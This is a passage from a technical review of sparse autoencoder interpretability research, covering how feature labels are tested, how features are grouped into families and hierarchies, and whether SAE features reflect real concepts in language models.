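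Using examples from the whole range can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, the weaker examples obscured the pattern, and the model wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.57 and 0.54 on the two tests, while a label written from the strongest examples scored 0.89 on both. Overall, the whole range worked slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not show this advantage.

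O'Neill and colleagues wrote each label from the five abstracts that activated the feature most strongly, but tested it on active abstracts of any strength, so their scores should reflect some of this problem. A test on only three active abstracts can still easily miss it. The feature they labeled "Gibbs Sampling and Variants" had a correlation above 0.99, but the titles of two of its three strongest abstracts mention the Gibbs algorithm and Gibbs distributions, not Gibbs sampling. The feature may respond to the name Gibbs more generally.

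*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the range of a feature's activations both to write its label and to test it. The labelling model receives ten documents, grouped by how strongly they activate the feature, with one group for inactive documents. A judging model then uses the label to assign 50 documents to these groups. The score is the rank correlation between the assigned and true groups, so a label has to predict how strongly the feature activates as well as whether it activates.

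Labels can be too broad even when the examples are clear. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature active on phrases like "said in a statement" and "said in an email". Its label was "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". That label would fit much of ordinary prose, yet it scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

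Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores to identify what is wrong with a label:

- Clarity tests whether a model can use the label to write texts that activate the feature more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness tests whether existing texts that contain the labelled concept activate the feature more than texts that don't.
- Purity tests whether the feature's strongest activations are limited to texts with that concept.
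- Faithfulness tests whether changing the feature's value makes the language model write more about the concept.

One feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that activated the feature contained the word. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts seldom uses the idiom.

Puri and colleagues also found that the labelling procedure affects clarity scores. For one set of SAE features, labels already published on the website Neuronpedia had an average clarity of 0.43, while labels produced with the team's own prompts and data preparation averaged 0.57. Showing the labelling model 50 texts that activate the feature, instead of 5, helped less, raising clarity from 0.56 to 0.60.

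Other groups have tried to prevent vague labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free text with a structured language for describing features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters its reference labels with a judging model, whose prompt warns against vague ones such as "things" or "important words".

### Inactive texts that are too easy

A label that is too broad can still score well because the inactive texts are usually random. Suppose a feature is active only on "Monday", but its label is "days of the week". A judging model will correctly accept 100 snippets containing "Monday". If only two of 100 random inactive snippets mention another day of the week, the model will wrongly accept those two and score 99% across the 200 snippets. If all the inactive snippets mention another day, it will wrongly accept all of them and score 50%.

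Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random inactive text rarely resembles the text that activates them. They suggest choosing inactive texts that activate other features with similar decoder directions. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for inactive sentences that resemble the active ones. They found that existing labels tend to be too broad, and that their harder test reveals biases in existing methods.

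Easy inactive texts may also help explain why studies disagree about whether wider SAEs score better. Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores rose from 0.70 with 16,000 features to 0.74 with 131,000, while Puri and colleagues found that clarity fell from 0.57 with 16,000 features to 0.46 with 65,000. Wider SAEs tend to have narrower features, so their labels are more likely to be too broad. A broad label barely lowers the detection score when the inactive texts are random, but it does lower clarity, because a model that follows the label will often write texts that don't activate the narrow feature.

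Random inactive texts also fail to reveal cases where a feature should be active but isn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases without using labels, so bad labels could not affect the results. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written texts did not explain the failures, since people who compared a sample of the failed texts with the original examples found 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for new texts that did activate the feature.

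High label scores are also weak evidence that training has found real structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Labels based on a feature's effect on the output

A label that predicts when a feature is active may not describe what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation. The texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

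Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to write labels from a feature's effect on the output. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It computes

token scores = W_U × LayerNorm(d)

where d is the feature's decoder direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the table of weights that turns the model's last vector into a score for each possible next token. A labelling model then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The second method, TokenChange, raises the feature's value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and uses the tokens whose scores change most.

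The group tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a judging model saw three sets of texts, one that the language model had written with the feature raised and two written with other features raised. The label passed if the judge matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

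For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from active texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj labels and 54.9% for TokenChange labels. On the input test, labels that combined the two output-based methods passed 53.1% of the time, only 3.5 points below labels from active texts. Labels based on both active texts and output tokens passed the input test about 67% of the time and also improved results on the output test.

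The two kinds of label often differ because one describes the text that activates a feature and the other describes the feature's effect on the output. One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Only the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The group compared labels from active texts with VocabProj labels for 100 features that passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and unrelated in 13%. In 23% they described complementary aspects of the feature, as in the "war" example, and in the other 23% the output-based label was more general.

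Output-based labels can also suggest what a seemingly dead feature responds to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for features with no known active texts, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they don't show that the features are active in ordinary text. Output-based labels are limited to what the model's vocabulary can express, and they may fail for features that track something like a token's position.

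## Grouping features into families

A feature's label and index number don't show how it relates to other features, such as how the feature for a broad topic relates to those for its subtopics. Researchers look for these relationships by comparing the decoder directions of features in SAEs of different sizes, or by counting how often features of the same SAE are active on the same texts.

### Feature splitting

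Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one. For example, "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". To trace such splits, O'Neill and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in a smaller SAE and every direction in a larger one. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The group then matched each feature in the larger SAE to the most similar feature in the smaller one. If several features match the same one, they may have split from it.

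One group of astrophysics features followed this pattern. All three main SAEs had a general feature for periodicity, and the larger ones added narrower features, such as "Quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars", which appeared only in the largest. Other features did not split. For example, the feature for O-type stars had almost the same direction in all three SAEs, with similarities above 0.98.

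A nearest match always exists, even for a feature with no real counterpart. In the largest SAE, features for Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies both matched a feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star. These topics have little in common, and the group suspects the matches come from their similar acronyms (LTB, LBG and LBV). *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a clearer case in GPT-2. An SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but its nearest match in an SAE with 768 features was for words like "suggest" and "note", with a similarity of only 0.352. When the "make sure" feature was active, the reconstruction error rose by 0.589 in the smaller SAE and by 0.293 in the larger one, so the smaller SAE was missing this information. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no match with a similarity above 0.7.

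High similarity doesn't guarantee a shared meaning either. When O'Neill and colleagues matched astrophysics features with machine learning features, they found ten pairs with similarities above 0.95 but little overlap in meaning. One pair was "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations".

The group also tested whether splitting proceeds in clean stages. If it did, matching the smallest SAE directly with the largest would give the same groups as matching them through the middle one. Apart from features that stayed the same in all three SAEs, the two sets of matches generally overlapped by 0 to 60%. This mismatch can't be attributed to width alone, because the SAEs also differ in k, and a higher k alone made their directions less similar.

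Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using sparse probing, which tests how well a few features can classify a known concept. They trained a classifier on one feature, then two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, recognising words that start with L took two features, one for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. A split like this does little harm, since an analyst can easily find both features and use them together.

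### The family algorithm

Splitting relates features of different SAEs. A feature family, a term that O'Neill and colleagues introduced, consists of features from a single SAE. It has a broad parent feature and narrower child features that tend to be active on the same texts as the parent. The group finds families as follows:

1. Keep only features whose labels have an F1 and a correlation of at least 0.8.
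2. For each pair of features i and j, count the abstracts on which both are active.
3. Divide this count by the number of abstracts on which feature i is active. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)
4. Drop values below 0.1.
5. Treat the remaining values as links between features and build a maximum spanning tree. This is the set of links with the highest total value that connects the features without forming a loop.
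6. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
7. Start from each feature with no incoming link and follow the links outward. The starting feature is the parent, and every feature reached belongs to its family.
8. Remove the parents, rebuild the tree and look for families again, for three rounds in total.
9. Remove near-duplicates, which are families that share more than 60% of their combined members.

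Suppose a parent P is active on 1,000 texts, and three other features, X, Y and Z, are active on 100, 60 and 40. Step 3 gives two values for each pair, one divided by each feature's frequency.

| Pair | Texts with both | Divided by first feature's frequency | Divided by second feature's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and X | 90 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| P and Y | 48 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| P and Z | 30 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
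| X and Y | 9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Only 9% of P's texts activate X, but 90% of X's texts activate P. One would expect this asymmetry between a broad concept and a narrower one. But a spanning tree needs one value per link, and O'Neill and colleagues do not specify how they combine the two. Keeping the smaller value would delete every link in the example.

If the larger value is used, the tree keeps the three links to P and drops the link between X and Y, which would close a loop. The first family is P, X, Y and Z. After P is removed, only the link between X and Y remains, so the second round produces a family of these two. It shares two of four members with the first family, or 50%, so it is kept in the last step. A rare feature can also belong to several families, because more than one frequent feature may link to it.

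Under this reading, two features are linked if at least a tenth of the texts that activate the rarer one also activate the other. That is well above chance for most pairs. In the largest SAE, 64 of 9,216 features are active per abstract, so the average feature is active on 0.7% of abstracts, and two unrelated features of average frequency would score about 0.007. But a feature active on more than 10% of abstracts would pass the threshold with almost any other feature by chance.

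### How good the families are

O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write one description of each family from the labels of its members. They then tested whether GPT-4o could use this description to predict which abstracts activated the family. The table shows medians, except in the last column. The parent–child ratio compares how often the children occur with their parent to how often they occur with each other. A family is "clean" if its description had an F1 and a correlation of at least 0.8.

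| Field | k | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent–child ratio | Features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 16 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 32 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 64 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 16 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 32 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 30% |
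| Machine learning | 64 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 41% |

Most features belong to no clean family. The group describes the lowest-scoring families as mostly spurious.

The parent–child ratios are highest in astrophysics, where children often occur with their parent but rarely with each other. In the largest machine learning SAE, children occur with each other almost as often as with their parent, so its families look more like clusters of related topics than hierarchies. Even a high ratio is weak evidence of a hierarchy, because a frequent parent occurs more often with any feature by chance. The ratio correlated only weakly with how well a family's description worked (rank correlation 0.22).

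Features in the same family occurred together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often as features in different families. This result is partly circular, because the algorithm groups features that occur together. When the comparison also accounted for how strongly the features were active, the advantage disappeared in the two smaller machine learning SAEs, with ratios of 0.89 and 1.07.

A comparison between the two fields gives better evidence. The astrophysics SAE had a "Machine Learning" family, with features for topics such as transformers, Gaussian processes and regression. The researchers matched each feature in this family with the nearest one in the machine learning SAE and swapped in that feature's label. The average correlation fell by only 0.07 and F1 by 0.06, even though the matched features' directions had an average similarity of 0.59. SAEs trained on different papers had therefore learned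 features for much the same set of topics, although this comparison doesn't test whether they formed the same hierarchy.

### Absorption

Co-activation can reveal a parent feature only if the parent is active when its children are. SAE training makes this less likely. Chanin and colleagues found that a general feature often does not activate in cases where a more specific feature activates instead, which they call feature absorption.

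The main example comes from an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seems to mean "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", but a feature specific to that word does. The "short" feature's decoder direction is only slightly aligned with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the first feature's. But its activation on "short" is about five times the first feature's usual activation, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

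The group then tested whether the model used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before setting the feature to zero, there was no significant effect, so the model had relied on that component to spell the word. Absorption may also explain why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature did not activate on the prefix "al-".

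Absorption occurs because it makes the code sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular unit directions p and q, and the activation for "short" is p + q. Two separate features can reconstruct it with values of 1 each. A single feature with the direction (p + q)/√2 can reconstruct it equally well with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the number of active features from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Under TopK, the SAE can then use another feature in the freed slot to reduce the error.

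Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing four properties. When the properties occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. They then made the second property occur only when the first did. The first feature no longer activated when the second property was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of both properties. The features for the two independent properties were unaffected.

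To measure absorption in language models, the group trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to detect each first letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for that letter. They counted a word as absorption if one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is weakened but still active. It also covers only spelling, so the rates may not apply to other concepts.

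Absorption can hide members of a family. In the earlier example, P and X were both active on 90 texts. If X absorbs P's direction on 85 of these, the two are active together on only 5, and the link falls from 0.90 to 0.05, below the threshold. The algorithm would then miss X even though X's concept is still a special case of P's. So a missing link doesn't show that two concepts are unrelated.

### When a parent replaces its children

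Sparsity can also have the opposite effect, with one general feature standing in for several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and derived when it is cheaper. In their model, each child concept has the direction v + αr, where v is the direction that the whole family shares and r is the child's own direction, at right angles to v and to the other children's. The number α measures how distinctive each child is. The cost of a code is its squared error plus λ for each active feature. If m children are present at once, then

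cost of using only child features = λm

cost of using only the parent feature = λ + α²m

Using the parent alone gives a lower loss if λ is greater than α²m/(m − 1). With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four, so the loss favors merging more when children often appear together. If only one child is present, the parent alone never gives a lower loss, because a single child feature reconstructs the activation exactly. That feature also carries the parent's direction, as the "short" feature did.

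The group compared the losses of the two codes directly in 30 artificial settings, and in all of them the formula predicted the point of the switch from one code to the other to within 15%. When the group trained SAEs on artificial data, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

The group then tested a consequence of the formula on SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a lexical database that places words like "apple" and "pear" under "fruit". For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than they matched the average child. This gap should be larger in families with a lower predicted threshold. On families set aside for the final test, the rank correlation between the gap and the predicted threshold was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling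 for family size. Random groups of children did not reproduce these correlations.

The group had first preregistered a different measure, which gave a correlation of +0.41, the opposite of the prediction. They traced that result largely to family size, then developed new measures, one for each layer, on 50 other families before running the final test. Testing on set-aside families makes a chance result less likely, but the evidence comes from one small model and one set of SAEs. A further experiment did not distinguish parents from children. Adding a parent direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, the same as adding a child direction.

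### Links between unrelated features

Co-activation can miss real relations, and it can also link unrelated features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined the common rule that one feature is a child of another if the second is active on nearly all of the first one's tokens. The fraction of the first feature's tokens on which the second is active, which they call activation coverage, is 0.90 for P and X in the earlier example.

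In an SAE on GPT-2 small, the group found a feature for time, active on words like "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. Activation coverage gave it three children. Two were narrower features about time, but the third was active on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was also weakly active on those words, and because any value above zero counted as active, the political feature got a perfect coverage score.

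Very frequent features cause a similar problem. One feature was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning that the group could identify, yet most of the interpretable, non-dense features had perfect coverage with it. O'Neill and colleagues' family algorithm should exclude many such parents, because it keeps only features with high label scores. But it also counts weak and strong activations equally, so it could still pair a time feature with a politics feature.

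Two features can also be active together when neither is broader than the other. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of features for different meanings of the same word, and several features in a cluster were active when the meaning was ambiguous. One cluster covered "how" as in "how are you?" and "you don't realise how tough this is", where neither meaning is a special case of the other.

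Cao and colleagues therefore add a "reconstruction condition". They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child is active, and treat the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where d_child and d_parent are the two decoder directions. Suppose that d* is (0.8, 0.6), the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1). The two products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. A parent at right angles to d* would bring the score down to 0, however well the child matched. In the time example, the two narrower time features had high scores and the political one had a much lower score.

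This test requires a separate probe for each child feature. It checks alignment with the feature's own activity, not with a human-defined concept, so if the feature responds to an odd mixture of texts, the probe will learn that mixture.

### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Some researchers change the SAE so that broad and narrow features form a hierarchy during training. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025. It arranges its features in nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each group must reconstruct the activation using only its own features, and training minimises the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors.

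This penalizes absorption more heavily. Suppose "starts with S" is in the innermost group and "short" is only in a larger one. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", the innermost group's reconstruction lacks that component and its error rises. Zhang and colleagues point out that the SAE may also drop the details that distinguish children at a lower λ than an ordinary SAE would, if an inner feature already covers the parent's direction. In that case, adding a child's own direction lowers the squared error by α² but raises the sparsity penalty by λ, so it reduces the total loss only if λ is below α².

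A Matryoshka SAE separates broad features from narrow ones but does not record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build this into the H-SAE. It has an ordinary TopK SAE at the top level and a small SAE under each top-level feature:

x_hat = sum over active parents of (parent's value × parent's direction + output of the parent's small SAE)

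Each small SAE has 16 or 64 child features and works in a low-dimensional space. It runs only if its parent is active, and at most one of its children can then be active, so the extra computation is small. The group trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in several languages. One parent responded to marriage in general, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and its children included divorce and engagement. H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary TopK SAEs, and the group reports that their features were at least as interpretable.

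The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues allows more than two levels. It assigns each feature a parent from an earlier level, or none, and sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first level must reconstruct the activation on its own, as must the first two levels together, and so on. Training periodically moves dead child features to parents that are often active or leave a large error.

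In a comparison of four designs on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features each, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than a TopK SAE. A Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones missed, did worse than TopK on both but reconstructed the activations best. The Tree SAE had the most parent–child pairs that met both the activation coverage and reconstruction conditions. This test favored it because its architecture and training are meant to enforce both conditions. Some of its pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and it had more dead features than the other designs.

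As an SAE grows, its broad features split into narrower ones. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) treats this splitting as evidence of a hierarchy inside the language model instead of trying to prevent it, and uses the splits to arrange the features in a "forest" of trees.

### Testing a hierarchy

Each of these designs has its own tests, which makes the designs hard to compare. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements that apply to all of them.

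| Requirement | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each feature corresponds to a concept that people can understand |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The child is more specific than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent are related in meaning |
| Activation implication | When a child is active, so is its parent |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strongly active as the child |
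| Frequent refinement | When a parent is active, at least one child often is too |
| Conditional correlation | When at least one child is active, the parent's value tends to rise with that of its strongest child |

Many earlier methods checked only activation coverage, which is the same as activation implication, one of the seven requirements. The last requirement detects what the group calls soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as a child strengthens.

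The group tested six kinds of SAE, all trained on representations of images, so the results may not carry over to text. The H-SAE has a hierarchy built in; for the others, the group built one from how often features were active together. About a third of an ordinary TopK SAE's features formed a hierarchy in which siblings were related and children were more specific than their parents. But the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and children were seldom active when their parents were. Matryoshka SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still had the soft form.

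The H-SAE did well on activation implication and frequent refinement, which its design encourages or guarantees. However, its child features were almost never more specific than their parent features, and many features had no clear meaning. This contrasts with the marriage example that Muchane and colleagues found in text. The data or the training settings could explain the difference, but these results show that forcing features to be active together does not make them related in meaning.

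Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a version of the Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active features instead of the width, where about a third of the features were at the third level or deeper. One parent feature in this hierarchy grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP, the image model behind these features, was trained on images paired with text, so the shared word probably brought these visually different things together. A hierarchy can therefore reflect how a model represents concepts without matching how a person would classify them.

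### Concepts that do not form a tree

A tree can show only that one concept is broader than another. The seven days all belong under "day of the week", but they also form a cycle in which Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. If an SAE had a feature for each day, a family algorithm could group them as siblings but would lose their order. Other concepts vary continuously. Clarke and colleagues describe two features, for "some of" and "all of", whose relative strengths track a range of meanings from "many of" to "almost all of". Neither feature is the parent of the other.

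Some researchers therefore think the natural unit is sometimes a group of features that together span a curve or a multidimensional space, called a manifold if it is smooth. Engels and colleagues found such groups among SAE features in 2024. O'Neill and colleagues applied the same method to their families. They ran abstracts through the SAE, set every feature outside one family to zero, and plotted the result along its main directions of variation. The points lay mostly on straight lines, one for each feature, and they concluded that the families were not manifolds.

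This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the plot would show mostly straight lines even if the original embeddings followed a curve. When only one feature of a family is active, the SAE can only scale that feature's decoder direction, so the plotted point must lie on a straight line, and children in a family are seldom active together.

A family of features can also be both hierarchical and multidimensional. According to work by Park and colleagues that inspired the H-SAE, a language model represents a category like "dog" in two parts. One direction indicates that the text is about a dog, and a separate low-dimensional space distinguishes the breeds, which form the corners of a shape in that space. The vector for "corgi" is then the "dog" vector plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

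Cao and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in GPT-2's original activations, which avoids the problem with plotting reconstructions. They plotted activations on which a parent feature's children were active, using the two main directions of variation. In two of their three examples, the children's encoder directions pointed towards separate clusters of activations. In the third, one child's direction pointed away from its cluster, which they attribute to overlap between the children or to a projection that failed to separate them.

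## Testing whether features are real concepts

A feature can have an accurate label and fit sensibly into a group of related features, yet still be an artifact of how the SAE was trained. A label is accurate if it predicts when the feature is active, which is possible even if the language model doesn't represent that concept. Researchers check for this by training SAEs on artificial data with known features, comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones, retraining with different seeds, and running standard benchmarks.

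### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so nobody can check an SAE against one. In artificial data, the experimenter decides what the features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 planted features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 of them were active in each artificial activation:

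x = sum over active features of (strength × direction)

The researchers trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20). For each planted feature, they found the closest decoder direction and checked whether its cosine similarity with the feature was above 0.8.

When all planted features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies instead ranged from about 6% of activations down to one in 300,000, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the planted features and the others 7–9%.

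The result is less surprising because nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Given the range of frequencies, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still capture most of their occurrences. Someone looking for a rare concept can't rely on high explained variance, because the SAE may still have missed that concept.

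The artificial task is harder than the real one in that its active features are more crowded, with 20 in 100 dimensions compared with 160 in 2,304 for one of the group's SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. But it is easier in that the planted features occurred independently, while real concepts are often correlated. The group repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose planted features are correlated and partly hierarchical. With k = 20, the average similarity between planted features and their closest decoder directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other three types.

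Training settings and scoring also matter. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same benchmark, using its recommended settings, and got average similarities of about 0.56 to 0.79. These scores are not strictly comparable, because Chanin matched each SAE feature to one planted feature, which left out the planted features that the SAE had no room for.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested the original SAE design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, on data with 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, some of them in parent–child pairs. In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the full set at a similarity of 0.95, and on average at most 3.6% of features had a match of their own. The typical planted feature had a best similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7, even though reconstruction was almost perfect. Doubling the training length in one setting changed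 almost nothing.

This result is weak evidence about SAEs in normal use, because the ones tested were not sparse. On average, between 75 and 123 features were active at once, compared with about 4 to 8 planted ones. There were more active features than dimensions, so the SAEs could reconstruct the data without finding the planted features. The experiment also left out common aids such as the auxiliary loss for dead features. Plascencia notes that recovery is possible in theory, so the failure is in what this kind of training achieves in practice.

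### Partly random autoencoders

On real activations, researchers can ask whether a trained SAE beats one that could not have learned much. *Sanity Checks* uses three such controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts everything else.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
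- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds above which features become active.

The soft-frozen version came from observing ordinary training. After 5% of the steps, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, though most of its decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

The group compared the controls with fully trained SAEs on label scores, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they picked the feature that best separated texts with a known concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. They then measured how accurately a classifier could detect the concept from that feature alone, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

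RAVEL tests whether features can be used for causal editing. It takes a fact such as "Paris is in France", copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and lets the language model continue the text. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. RAVEL trains a mask to choose which features to copy. Its score is the average of two numbers, one for changing the intended attribute and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

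The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

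The paper's summary reports that the controls match trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and label scores (0.87 against 0.90). The control scores come from different controls, though. The frozen decoder did well on sparse probing but poorly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did well on causal editing but poorly on sparse probing. Across all the models, layers and SAE types in the study's main comparison, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on one-feature probing and causal editing.

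Among the controls, soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched trained ones on label scores, but only about 30% of features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. Some of these high-scoring features are probably interpretable because similar words have similar activations, so a random direction with a high threshold will respond to a few related words.

We learn little from causal editing outside this one layer. At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs and controls both scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about what an edit with no effect would score.

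### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen control is only partly random, because training can still change its directions. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 at right angles to that value, and training determines where this component points. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is easily large enough to represent a concept.

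The researchers argue that such an SAE cannot have found real features. They calculate that the chance that an arbitrary concept's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is less than 1 in 10^315. This calculation rules out a close match, but a feature that points partly along a concept can still be useful for detecting or editing it.

They also repeated the experiment with tighter limits. The table adds the fully trained SAE and a frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions.

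| Minimum cosine to start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Probing and causal editing scores hardly fall as the limit on how far the directions can move tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But the causal editing score drops to 0.562 when the directions cannot move at all, which suggests that even a small learned component accounts for much of the editing performance. The smaller differences in causal editing scores are within the variation between seeds.

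Sparse probing doesn't follow this pattern, and an experiment by Chanin explains why. Chanin took a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its decoder directions, so each feature was still active on the same texts but contributed the wrong direction. Chanin also made a version with random weights throughout and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original SAE.

| Measure | Trained | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
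|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

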